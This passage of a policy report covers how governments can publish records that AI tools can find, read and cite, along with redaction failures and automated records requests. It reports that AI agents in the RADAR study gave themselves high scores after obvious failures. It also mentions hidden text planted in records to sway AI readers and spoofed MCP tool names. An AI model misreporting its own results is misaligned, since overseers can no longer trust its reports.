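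Siebenmann and colleagues did not test their system without the field descriptions, so their results don't show how much the descriptions helped. The case for documentation rests mainly on how the method works, with some support from other research. In *OfficeQA Pro*, accuracy rose by a relative 21% when document names, dates and table titles were added to the text fragments an agent searched.

### What a data dictionary restores

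A *data dictionary* is a list that explains each column of a dataset, including its meaning, its unit and the values it can hold. For the city's table, it works best if the city also gives the year and the source of money their own columns:

```
department,fiscal_year,fund,amount
Parks and recreation,2026,general,3600
Parks and recreation,2026,grants,350
Parks and recreation,2027,general,3700
Parks and recreation,2027,grants,500
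```

| Column | Meaning | Unit or values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `department` | City department. "Parks and recreation" excludes playground construction, which is in the capital budget. | Text |
| `fiscal_year` | Year the money is for. Figures for 2026 are adopted and figures for 2027 are proposed. | 2026, 2027 |
| `fund` | Source of the money: the city's general fund or outside grants. | `general`, `grants` |
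| `amount` | Budgeted amount, excluding transfers between departments. | Thousands of US dollars |

The new layout restores the information in the two-level heading by putting the year and source beside every amount, and the dictionary restores the unit and the footnote. A program that adds the two 2027 rows gets 4,200, and a model given the dictionary can report this as a proposed $4.2 million, excluding playgrounds. The dictionary also identifies the 2027 figures as proposals, which the printed table in the PDF did not.

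The same dictionary would help with the other formats. It would explain what `grants` means in the JSON and supply the missing unit. If the city can't change its original CSV, a dictionary entry can state that the second and third columns cover 2026 and the last two cover 2027. This is clumsier than correcting the file, because a program has to follow the instruction correctly every time.

A data dictionary helps only if the model receives it. Zurich's field descriptions reached the model because the researchers built a system to pass them along. If a city posts its dictionary as a separate PDF, a chatbot that downloads the CSV may never open it. Renaming the last column `amount_usd_thousands` protects against the worst mistake, because the unit then stays in the same file as the numbers.

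## Letting AI tools find, open and cite a record

A well-labelled CSV doesn't help a resident if her chatbot can't find or open it. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (2026), Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues list the usual reasons why a government page is missing from the search indexes that chatbots rely on. The site's rules may block the crawler, or the page may have no links from other pages, return an error or require a login. The researchers were fellows of the US Digital Corps, a federal technology programme.

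### Getting into the index

A *sitemap* is a file that lists the addresses of a site's pages, usually with the date each one last changed. It lets a crawler reach a budget that human visitors can find only through a search form. Each entry in a catalogue such as Data.gov has a title, a publisher and a description that people can search. If a city's budget file is named `FY27_v3_final.pdf`, an entry headed "City budget 2027, including parks and libraries" gives a search engine words to match.

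Those words matter even for well-known sites. According to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, a Library of Congress official said at a House hearing in July 2026 that 95% of Congress.gov traffic arrives through outside links, mostly from search engines. The site lists bills by exact title and number, whereas most people search by subject.

A catalogue can list only the records that agencies submit. Federal agencies must send the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) copies of many of the reports they write for Congress. A project of the American Governance Institute (2026), an advocacy group, found in a preliminary count that GPO had received about 1,060 of nearly 3,300 such reports. The institute told the same House subcommittee that Congress still publishes "like we live in the 1950s".

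Once a page is in the index, its address has to keep working. If a redesign of the city's website changes every address, search results and old chatbot citations lead to an error page, or to the home page at best. Redirecting the old addresses to the new ones fixes this, but someone has to remember to do it at each redesign.

The page also has to contain the record when a tool fetches it. Mendoza and colleagues tested AI search tools on two federal sites that load their figures with scripts: USAspending, which tracks federal contracts and grants, and CDC PLACES, which publishes local health estimates. The tools failed to answer 68% of the questions about USAspending and all of the questions about PLACES. The researchers attributed these failures largely to the scripts, which most page-fetching tools don't run. A more advanced tool that operated a real browser loaded USAspending, but it chose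 the wrong filters, took more than 16 minutes and gave a wrong answer.

Those tests date from 2025, and newer agents handle browsers better. Running a browser is still slower and more expensive than reading text, so a tool that answers in a few seconds may not use one. An agency can fix this by having its server put the figures in the HTML it first sends. Staff can check this by opening the page's source in a browser and searching for "4,200".

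### What RADAR measured

The RADAR study by Jordan and colleagues, which covered public services in 166 countries, had two parts.

In the first, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each held short conversations as a resident of each country, asking about 20 services such as renewing an identity card, filing taxes or seeing a doctor. Two AI models scored the answers out of ten. An answer could earn three points for *verifiability* (citing official sources with working links), three for being specific, three for depth and one for being open about uncertainty.

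In the second part, AI agents had to find the official service for getting a birth certificate and go as far as the login. One group read each page's code and another worked from screenshots. The agents scored their own attempts against a six-part rubric, and another model audited the logs. In early trials the agents had given themselves nines and tens after obvious failures, so the researchers required evidence for each score.

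Chat scores were higher than average agent scores in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points. The gap was widest in Saudi Arabia and South Africa (5.12 points each) and narrowest in Côte d'Ivoire (0.49). The gap was about the same in rich and poor countries. Estonia came first overall with 8.18, and the United States came 40th with 7.03.

The size of the gap (2.37) is hard to interpret because the two scales give points for different things. Nearly every chat answer (98.9%) got the point for openness about uncertainty, while 84% of agent observations got nothing for "structured access", which covers interfaces built for machines, and both results widen the gap. The differences between countries are more informative. A standard UN index of digital government accounts for 69% of the variation in chat scores but only about a quarter of the variation in agent scores, so a country can do well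 on the usual rankings and still give agents poor access.

The finding about links matters most for records. Verifiability averaged 2.04 out of 3 for high-income countries and 1.04 for low-income ones, while the gap between the two groups was 0.40 or less on the other parts of the chat score. People in low-income countries therefore tend to get answers about as detailed as anyone else's, but with wrong or dead links.

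Jordan and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, so a wrong answer with a good official link could score well, while a correct answer without a source lost points. The scores for individual answers were also imprecise. Gemini gave scores about 1.4 points higher than DeepSeek, and the two judges were within a point of each other on only 48% of the answers they both scored. Their differences mostly cancel out when averaged over a whole country, and they ranked countries almost identically.

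The agent results cover only one service, birth certificates, and all the agents connected from a single region of the United States. A portal that blocks foreign visitors would look unreachable even if residents use it every day. Birth certificates also require forms and logins, unlike a published budget, so the agent scores probably overstate how hard it is to reach a record.

### What crawler rules can and can't do

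Many sites have a `robots.txt` file, which tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The city's might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first group bars every crawler that the file doesn't name from the search pages. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, recently introduced the `Content-Signal` line. It gives separate preferences for search, for use as input to an AI tool, and for training (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). The last two lines bar GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, from the whole site.

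OpenAI uses other crawlers to build its search index (OAI-SearchBot) and to open pages needed to answer a user's question (ChatGPT-User), so the resident's chatbot could still open the budget under these rules. It probably couldn't if the webmaster copied a longer blocklist from the internet.

It is harder to decide whether a public body should refuse to let AI companies train on its pages. If a model isn't trained on the city's pages, it is more likely to rely on other sources, but training on the 2026 budget may leave it still repeating those figures in 2028.

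The only count of government sites that block AI crawlers, in Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*, covers 100 sites. Ten blocked AI crawlers by name, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Nine sites barred GPTBot, six barred ChatGPT-User and five barred OAI-SearchBot. These rates are close to those for the web as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, and about 6% fully blocked crawlers that respond to a user's request.

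Counting only the crawlers blocked by name in `robots.txt` understates the obstacles. Zyte found a web application firewall, a filter that can reject visitors without any entry in `robots.txt`, on 80 of the 100 sites. JavaScript hindered scrapers on 33 sites, rate limits on 15, and tests that a visitor is human on 8. Zyte rated most of the sites simple or easy to access, but it sells scraping tools designed to get past barriers, and a chatbot that gives up after one refusal would have a harder time.

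If a budget office blocks AI tools from its site, people can still ask those tools about the parks budget, and the tools are left to answer from sites that remain open. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites. The study included no government sites and draws no conclusion about how this blocking affects chatbots' answers.

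`robots.txt` also works only if crawlers comply with it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* summarises an experiment in which researchers put test versions of the file on their own servers and found that compliance varied with the type of bot. Crawlers can also hide their identity. *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that 300 publishers were lobbying Congress in September to pass the bill of that name, which would fine AI crawlers up to $53,000 per violation for doing so.

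### When crawlers overload the server

Agencies have a good reason to restrict crawlers. On June 16, 2026, AI bot traffic rose so much that Congress.gov began to crash. The Library of Congress started requiring visitors to prove they were human, and 98% of the traffic disappeared.

That figure counts requests rather than people, and it doesn't show how much of the lost traffic was useful. First Branch Forecast points out that some of it came from people building tools to make congressional data easier to follow. A chatbot that opens a bill because a constituent asked about it fails the same test.

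Libraries and museums ran into problems with bots earlier. Of 43 institutions surveyed by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group on digital collections, 39 reported recent traffic spikes, according to Dataconomy. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, so the share doesn't show how common the problem is. According to the survey, as described in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025), the problem often surprises staff because many analytics packages filter out bots. Staff may therefore miss a first wave that only raises the load on a server, which recovers once the bots move on.

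The harm automated requests do to a site depends on what each request makes the server do, as well as on how many there are. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that AI agents looking for public school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on June 17. The department said it had seen no impact on its services. A server can send a stored copy of an ordinary page, but a search makes it query the database again, and a crawler that follows every combination of filters can generate millions of different searches. The DropTimes' *How AI Crawlers Are Disrupting Government Websites* identifies search pages and other pages built on demand as the weak points of government sites. Stroshane (2026) writes in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* that the American Library Association has been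 receiving reports of bots running automated searches of library catalogues.

| Measure | Effect on the server | Effect on a resident's chatbot | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test that the visitor is human | Sheds most automated traffic at once | Locks it out | Stops useful tools too |
| `robots.txt` ban on training crawlers | Removes those that obey | None, if other crawlers stay free | Voluntary |
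| Limit on requests per address | Caps the load from each address | Small, since it needs only a few pages | Scrapers can switch addresses |
| Stored copies of pages | Makes each request cheap | None | No help with searches |
| Bulk file | Replaces thousands of requests with one | Helps tools that can run code | Crawlers may never look for it |

A bulk file reduces crawler traffic only if crawlers use it. Downloading the city's 50,000 inspection records as a single CSV takes one request, while collecting them page by page takes 50,000. But general-purpose crawlers follow links from page to page, and nothing in that routine leads them to a bulk download. Congress.gov was overloaded even though Congress has published bulk data on bills for about a decade and the site has had an API since 2022, which had received 1.3 billion requests by September 2025.

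Rate limits work best against crawlers that follow the rules. openDemocracy quotes a site operator who describes scrapers rotating addresses "endlessly" while the site runs on finite bandwidth and volunteer time. A strict limit per address can restrict a library where fifty people share one connection, while a scraper using a thousand addresses continues.

Jordan and colleagues recommend limiting request rates before blocking, and challenging visitors for suspicious behaviour, not simply for being automated. This fits the evidence, but since searches cause most of the damage, the strictest controls belong on the search form, while the records themselves stay open as stored pages and files. The human test is reasonable in an emergency like June 16, but leaving it on every page makes the record unreachable for anyone who relies on an AI tool.

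Blocking training crawlers could remove a lot of traffic with little harm to residents. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) estimates that 89.4% of AI crawler traffic serves training or mixed purposes rather than search. But that figure includes crawlers used for both training and search, and blocking those also removes the site from AI answers.

### APIs and MCP servers

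GPO has the fullest set of official machine interfaces. It offers sitemaps, news feeds, bulk XML files, an API, and a service for building links to particular documents and their metadata. Since January 2026 it has also run a public preview of the MCP server mentioned earlier. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* explains that the server is meant to give models a trusted place to look up anything published after their training ended.

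Mendoza and colleagues built two trial MCP servers, for CDC PLACES and USAspending. In their example, a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The chatbot finds a tool whose description matches the question and fills in the year (2018), health measure (`DENTIST`) and type of area (county) that the tool needs. The server turns these into a correctly formed API request and returns the figure, which the chatbot puts into a sentence.

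Without the MCP servers, ChatGPT and Gemini got none of the USAspending questions right and 2.1% of the PLACES questions. Better prompts barely helped, and when the researchers asked the models to write API requests themselves, only 17% were valid. However, the models picked out the right value almost every time when given a simulated API response containing the answer, so their difficulty was in retrieving the data. With the servers, accuracy rose to 95%.

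The comparison is imperfect because the MCP trials ran on Claude, while the near-zero figures came from ChatGPT and Gemini. The report's summary also gives 18% as the starting point. Every question had a single numeric answer that the dataset contained. Still, the change of model is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, since all the models did well once they had the data.

The servers also made the model more likely to attempt an answer, even when it had no suitable tool. In preliminary trials without them, ChatGPT declined to answer 22% of the questions and Gemini 80%. With them, the model declined in 3.4% of trials. Users who get no answer will look elsewhere, but they probably won't if they get a wrong figure attributed to a federal agency.

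Other official servers are appearing. India's server for official statistics has grown from 7 products to 21. The US Census Bureau has released one that doesn't yet cover all its data, according to Paubox. Volunteers and companies have built unofficial servers for Census and USAspending data, and Mendoza and colleagues warn that these can contain errors or leave out context. An attacker could also copy an official server's tool names and intercept users' questions. The researchers propose a federal registry of vetted servers, possibly on Data.gov.

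Very little is known about who uses these APIs and MCP servers. The 1.3 billion requests to the Congress.gov API show heavy demand from software, but not how many people that software serves. Neither GPO nor the Census Bureau appears to have published usage figures for its MCP server. A person often has to know that a server exists, find it and configure an application to use it, which Mendoza and colleagues call impractical for the general public. In August 2025, ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to federal websites. For now, most residents' questions will reach ordinary web pages, so a city with no API has little reason to start with MCP.

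### Does anything read llms.txt?

An `llms.txt` file is a plain-text guide at the top level of a website that points AI models to its most important pages, with a line or two about each. It takes an afternoon to write. Vendors promote it as a way to get cited by chatbots. Public bodies have little business competing for citations, but a plain list of authoritative records is harmless.

There seems to be no good evidence that AI tools fetch the file on their own. The available figures count only the websites that have one. StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) found the file on 10% of 10,000 leading sites in January and on 6% of 7,636 in February, but the samples differ, so the fall may not mean that any site deleted its file. In Gao's interface experiments, agents with a text file of instructions completed every task. This suggests that such a guide helps a tool that has it, but doesn't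 show that a chatbot would look for one.

Jordan and colleagues call the file cheap and "worth piloting", which seems right if the agency then checks its server logs for requests from AI crawlers. The sitemap comes first in any case, because search engines have been shown to read sitemaps.

### Checking an answer against the record

A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Mendoza and colleagues found that chatbots linked to the CDC PLACES website while giving figures they had queried incorrectly or falsely attributed to it. A user who followed the link would find a real federal site and might well check no further. To catch the error, the reader needs a citation that leads to the exact place in the exact version of the record.

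Links to specific places in a record help AI tools open and cite it. Adding `#page=212` to the address of a PDF makes most browsers open it at that page, and an agency can give every table in an HTML budget its own anchor. If the agency puts these links in the table of contents, a tool can copy them.

A reader also needs to know when the agency published the record and what period its figures describe, since the two can differ a lot. The 2023 release of CDC PLACES uses 2021 survey data for 29 of its measures, and Mendoza and colleagues found this stated only in API documentation on a third party's website. A chatbot asked for 2023 figures could easily return the 2021 ones.

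Version history matters when a record changes after publication. The city could keep the proposed budget at one permanent address and the adopted budget at another, each linking to the other, with a third address that always leads to the latest version. A citation to the proposed budget would then still work in two years, and the reader would see that the council has since replaced it. If the city overwrites the file instead, an answer that correctly cited the proposed budget in May will seem made up to someone who checks it in July. Congress.gov has a similar gap. When Congress folds one bill into another, the first effectively disappears from the user's view.

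A *digital signature* makes forgery detectable. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one digit since the signing, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. GPO signs many of its PDFs this way, and PDF software shows the result of the check when a person opens the file.

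A valid signature shows where the file came from and that nobody has altered it. The proposed budget's signature stays valid after the council adopts a different budget, so a signature can't replace the dates. It also covers only the file, not the text a parser extracts from it or the sentence a model writes from that text. Jordan and colleagues suggest that governments could sign the responses their own servers send to AI tools, which would protect the figure until it reaches the chatbot. To check the chatbot's sentence, the resident still has to open the budget at the right page and look for 4,200.

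## Redaction, privacy and automated requests

The invented city can publish its whole budget, but its log of park complaints contains the names and phone numbers of the people who complained. Records laws generally allow or require an agency to withhold such details and require it to release the rest. The file's format determines how staff remove the private details and what can go wrong.

One entry in the log might look like this:

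```
id,date,park,complainant,phone,details
1041,2026-05-02,Elm Street,Dana Ortiz,555-0142,"Broken swing. My son Leo cut his hand."
```

Staff can delete the `complainant` and `phone` columns from 20,000 rows in one step, and a colleague can confirm in seconds that they are gone. On a scan of the same log, someone would have to find and cover 40,000 items. But deleting those columns leaves the boy's name in the `details` column, so a person or a program still has to read every complaint, as they would on paper.

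The file also needs to mark where information was withheld. FOIA requires federal agencies to show how much they deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible. A black box on a scan shows where and roughly how much was deleted. An empty cell in a CSV could mean that the city withheld the name or that the caller never gave one, so a chatbot asked how many complaints were anonymous might count all 20,000. A code such as `withheld_privacy`, explained in the data dictionary, prevents this.

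### What a careless redaction leaves behind

| Form | How staff withhold something | What a careless job leaves in the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan | Replace the pixels with black ones | A text layer made before the blackout |
| PDF with a text layer | Delete the characters as well as covering them | The words under the box, comments, earlier versions of the page |
| HTML page | Remove the text before the server sends the page | Text that a style rule hides from view |
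| CSV file | Delete columns and edit free text | Names inside the free text |
| Excel workbook | Copy the permitted values into a new file | Hidden columns and tabs, formulas, stored copies of source data |
| API | Leave the field out of the response | A field that the website doesn't show but the API still returns |

A parser that extracts the text under a black redaction box may not detect the box. A chatbot could then include a withheld name in its answer, and the resident who asked would have no reason to think anyone had tried to remove it. A record can also contain hidden text that someone planted to influence AI systems that read it.

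A spreadsheet can expose far more at once than a badly drawn redaction box on a page, which usually exposes one detail. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request about the number of officers at each rank. The spreadsheet it released had a hidden tab with the surnames, initials and roles of its entire workforce, about 9,500 officers and other employees. Some of them were at risk of attack by paramilitaries. The UK's information regulator fined the force £750,000 in 2024.

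Even a complete deletion fails if readers can calculate the missing figure from those that remain. Suppose the city withholds one of three library managers' salaries but publishes the other two, $110,000 and $95,000, and the total of $310,000. Anyone can subtract to find the third salary, $105,000. A printed table has the same flaw, but software can run the subtraction across thousands of tables. The usual remedies are to withhold a second figure or round the total.

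Converting everything to images, as the IRS did with Form 990 returns, avoids releasing hidden columns but removes the structured data. Building a new file that contains only the approved values is safer. This is harder where a requester is entitled to the agency's own file, as under the Kansas rule, because the formulas that make a workbook useful can also reveal withheld figures.

### The Epstein files

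Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges. The U.S. *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) gave the Justice Department 30 days from November 19, 2025 to publish its unclassified records about him in a "searchable and downloadable format". The department could withhold victims' personal information, but not anything merely to spare an official embarrassment, and it had to publish a written justification for its redactions. The Act does not define "searchable" or require tags, metadata or structured data.

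The first release, on December 19, contained 4,085 PDFs with 9,659 pages. Wyatt (2025) examined them for the PDF Association, the format's industry body, in *A case study in PDF forensics*. None of the PDFs was tagged. In the files he sampled, the text layer came from character recognition of variable quality and was mostly wrong for one handwritten sign. The photographs were only 96 dots per inch. Some apparent scans were unusually clean and had exactly the same tilt on every page, so Wyatt thinks it highly likely that they began as digital documents. If so, the department replaced accurate text with error-prone character recognition. A search for a name in files like these can miss it.

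Within days, news sites reported that anyone could read the redacted passages by copying and pasting them, as in IBTimes UK's *'Incompetent' Trump Administration Filing Error Allows Public To Unredact Epstein Files*. Wyatt disagreed, because the black boxes he checked were part of the image, with no text underneath. In the reports he investigated, the recoverable text came from court exhibits that the department had published earlier, with boxes drawn over text that could still be copied. He did find smaller leaks in the form of some hidden metadata and a fixed-width typeface, which lets a reader work out how many characters a box covers and so narrow down the possible names.

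The release of January 30, 2026 was far larger, with some 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images (The Washington Times, 2026), and it went much worse. By the following Monday the department had withdrawn several thousand items, after lawyers told a judge that sloppy redactions had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. The exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs showing faces, some unredacted and some only partly obscured (PBS, 2026). The department blamed "technical or human error".

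DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes how journalists at the German broadcaster then spent months comparing versions of the archive. They computed a hash for every file in an early copy and for more than 800,000 files collected from the department's site by mid-February. More than 500,000 files had disappeared in between, though some may have gone for reasons unrelated to privacy. Dozens of the remaining files still identified survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, staff had removed a survivor's name from every page but the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. One dataset contained two copies of a call to a tip line, one with the caller's phone number bleeped out and the other with both the number and the caller's full name.

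The department's inspector general announced an audit in April, and in November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the handling of the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

Most of the failures DW describes happened because someone missed a name, and publishing images did not prevent them. Accurate text would have helped, because an agency with a list of the people it must protect can search every page for each name. Such a search would have caught the slip at the end of the transcript. The agency can also look for near-identical files with different redactions. Staff can run these checks on the best text they hold, whatever format they publish afterwards.

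Withdrawing a file does little once people have copied it. DW could trace the missing files only because a data preservation project had kept them, and others can keep copies too.

Federal agencies are turning to AI to process FOIA requests. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) lists Google tools at Customs and Border Protection, Microsoft tools at the Interior Department and Veritone tools at the Justice Department. Almost 20% of the agencies that answered a National Archives survey already used AI or machine learning on requests, according to Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). The National Archives warned that such tools can't replace a professional's judgement about exemptions.

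In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has litigated records requests for journalists, proposes sorting FOIA tasks by risk. He rates acknowledging a request or removing duplicates as low-risk, because a mistake does little harm, and the decisions at the core of FOIA as high-risk. His caution makes sense for large releases. If one page in ten of a 3.5-million-page release held a detail that needed protection, a tool that caught 99.9% of those pages would still miss 350.

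### Practical obscurity

Redaction protects facts that an agency can identify as private, but other facts are public individually and sensitive only when combined. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or summary of arrests and convictions, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They argued that the entries were already public, since each came from a police station or court.

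All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet. Justice John Paul Stevens contrasted records that a person might find by diligently searching courthouses and police stations around the country with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He wrote that people had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

The Court was ruling on a summary that the government had already compiled. An agency that publishes scattered records today compiles nothing itself, but an AI agent can compile them for anyone who asks. Suppose a woman moves to the invented city to escape a violent former partner. She appears in a list of dog licences, the minutes of a planning meeting and the property register. Finding her once meant visiting several offices in the right city, but an AI agent could search all three records in minutes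 if they were online. Machine-readable formats make that search faster and more accurate, so the privacy objection applies directly to the case for them.

One reply to privacy concerns is that agencies should decide what to withhold based on its content, never its format. An address that is too dangerous to publish in a CSV is also too dangerous to publish in a scan, because a model can transcribe the scan for a fifth of a cent. Poor formats also keep blind residents from reading records, while data brokers can easily pay to convert them. Many US states already withhold by content when they give victims of domestic violence a substitute address for public records.

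This reply is a convincing argument against using scans to protect privacy, but it doesn't fully answer Stevens, because each record about the woman looks harmless to the clerk who reviews it. An agency can reduce the risk by publishing a neighbourhood instead of an address, or a month instead of a date, but people with legitimate uses for the detail would lose it.

Another reply is to limit bulk access to some records. Federal courts do this in Social Security and immigration cases, where Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the public read the full electronic file at the courthouse but only the docket and the court's decisions remotely. A city could let residents, or chatbots acting for them, look up complaints one at a time without offering the whole log for download.

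A limit on bulk access protects the public from data brokers, but it does little for the woman in the example, because her former partner needs only a few lookups. A substitute address does protect her. The limit also hinders a researcher who needs every case to find out whether judges treat similar people differently. An agency therefore has to decide on limits separately for each type of record. Complaint logs and family court files may justify limits. Budgets, contracts and restaurant inspections contain little personal information, so privacy is a poor reason to publish them as scans.

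### Records requests at scale

Companies that can't download a dataset can request it. In November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* investigated startups that collect records from thousands of agencies and turn them into sales leads for businesses that sell to governments. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), two of these companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send roughly 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate it would send 1.7 million requests, the record number the federal government received last year, in less than six months.

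Even a few requests can burden a small office. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, SmartProcure went from about one request a year to one a quarter, and other companies began sending them monthly or more often. The town clerk who answers them also handles the budget, vendor payments and tax disputes. In Colchester, one of Vermont's largest towns, most requests now come from outside, including from companies that sell the records. The deputy town manager told Newsday that little or nothing about this is illegal.

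Some bulk requests are political. Metric Media, a right-wing network with more than a thousand sites of auto-generated articles, has filed thousands of requests for voter rolls, school curricula and information on transgender inmates, according to CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). One of its founders disputed the count and said it had sent far more. New Mexico reprimanded the group in 2023 for selling voter data it had obtained through its requests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several a minute.

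People who ask a chatbot to draft a single request are a separate group. David Cuillier of the University of Florida concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29% of the requests that the Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. The figure covers one department in one month, and requests elsewhere may differ. It also doesn't measure how many of those requests were automated, since a parent who has never written to an agency might use a chatbot because the law is confusing.

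AI is only part of the reason for the backlog. Federal requests nearly doubled in five years to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of FOIA officers stayed the same, according to CJR. Massoglia (2026), in *People are requesting more government records than ever*, also attributes the growth to public interest in accountability and to requests from advocacy groups and corporations. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in 11 jurisdictions, covering court claims and complaints as well as records requests. They think such surges are probably widespread, but volumes began to rise around the launch of ChatGPT at only some of the twelve services they plotted.

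### New limits in Indiana and California

Indiana's legislature passed the most detailed response to automated requests, with no votes against. The law took effect in July 2026, and the Indiana Office of the Public Access Counselor's *Overview of Changes to the Access to Public Records Act (APRA)* (2026) explains it to agencies. Agencies may require requesters to verify their address and pass a test showing that they are human. They may give priority to residents and to people who declare a civic, journalistic, academic or personal purpose. They may also charge out-of-state and automated requesters the agency's actual costs, up to $25 an hour or 25 cents a page, and waive the fee if the request serves the public interest.

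An agency cannot refuse a request merely because it seems automated, but it can refuse one that it suspects involves "data scraping". The law defines this as using an automated system to extract data from websites and other internet sources, which fits a written records request poorly. The guidance supplements this definition with examples of suspicious requests, including one for a spreadsheet of every purchase since 2021 and one for a court docket database "in JSON or XML". It lists asking for structured formats as a warning sign.

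Under that guidance, asking for a good format counts against the requester, but FOIA lets every requester name a format, as the nonprofit in the Form 990 case did. A reporter checking a county's contracts would send nearly the same request as SmartProcure. According to the guidance, its examples are only indicators, but a clerk with a backlog has an incentive to treat them as grounds for refusal.

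In the *Reporters Committee* decision, the Supreme Court held that a requester's purpose does not affect whether FOIA requires disclosure. States can set different rules, and in 2013 the Court allowed Virginia to limit its records law to its own citizens. Rules based on residence or purpose are easier to apply to honest requesters, so an out-of-state journalist who answers truthfully may wait longer and pay more than a company that has a local resident sign its requests.

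California instead limited who can request records. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law, which the governor signed on September 30, does not count AI systems as "persons" who can request records. Human beings may still use AI to make requests if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This protects a parent who uses a chatbot to request records. The effect on the largest senders is less clear, because corporations remain persons under the law and the volume limit applies only to human beings. The law also seems to let chatbots open published pages, since reading them requires no request.

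Another California bill, AB 1821, originally included high fees. Its author dropped them after opposition but kept longer deadlines, according to the First Amendment Coalition (2026), which opposes the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1821* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, which would give an agency ten business days to say whether it holds a record and will release it, and 14 more in unusual circumstances.

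Schmitz and colleagues conclude that fees and similar obstacles are the fastest response to a flood of requests but often make access less equal. A $25 charge, for example, may deter a resident with one question but is trivial to a startup with $50 million in funding. Australia's government has considered bringing back freedom-of-information fees, citing AI-generated requests.

### Would publishing the data reduce requests?

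Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters, and argues that they should post commonly requested information in advance. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told CJR that agencies often ignore their duty to post repeatedly requested records, and that following it could reduce their workload, though her claims and Kwoka's are informed judgements rather than measurements.

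The argument for publishing data before anyone requests it is strongest for purchasing records. Companies that sell leads to vendors want to know what a town bought, from whom, at what price and when the contract ends. Several companies ask for the same data, which towns usually keep in an accounting system and which contains little personal information. A monthly CSV would answer all of them, and a reporter or a resident's chatbot could use it too. If requests still came in, the clerk could often reply with a link, though in Georgia a requester can insist on receiving the underlying data.

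Published data might also prompt new requests. A company that can see every contract may ask for the losing bids, and Panton's later requests were more specific than the first ones. Senders that use a template may never check a town's website, just as crawlers kept overloading Congress.gov even when bulk files were available. Publication can't help with requests for personal files. Many federal requests come from people who want their own immigration records, which no agency could post.

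By June 2027 every public agency in Indiana must report how many requests it received and how many it suspected of being automated. If counties that post their purchases received fewer requests than similar counties that don't, that would support Kwoka's argument, although counties that choose to post them may differ in other ways.

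## Avoiding records shaped for one vendor's tools

Agencies that publish more records before anyone requests them also have to consider whose tools they are publishing for. A record is shaped for one vendor when the publisher's choices give that company's users better access than people who use another tool or no tool at all. An agency might choose a format because one model reads it best, or write pages so that particular AI products pick them up. It might offer data through a single company's connector, contract or chatbot, or use a vendor's benchmark or parser to decide which files count as readable.

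### Formats that suit one model

Suppose the invented city tests its budget with one chatbot, gets better answers from a Markdown table, and replaces the HTML page with a Markdown file. The next model update could undo that improvement, but the budget would still be harder for people to read. Most browsers show a Markdown file as plain text, with vertical bars where the table should be, and a screen reader finds no header cells to announce.

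The experiments on table formats include no example of an agency that made the mistake of shaping its records for one vendor's tools. The differences between HTML and Markdown in those experiments were small, so they give a city little reason to drop either format.

### Pages written to be cited

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means changing a page so that AI products are more likely to find it, cite it or repeat its contents. Businesses do it to win customers. Jordan and colleagues recommend it to governments too, along with clear, current pages that crawlers can reach. Their paper doesn't report that any agency has rewritten its records this way.

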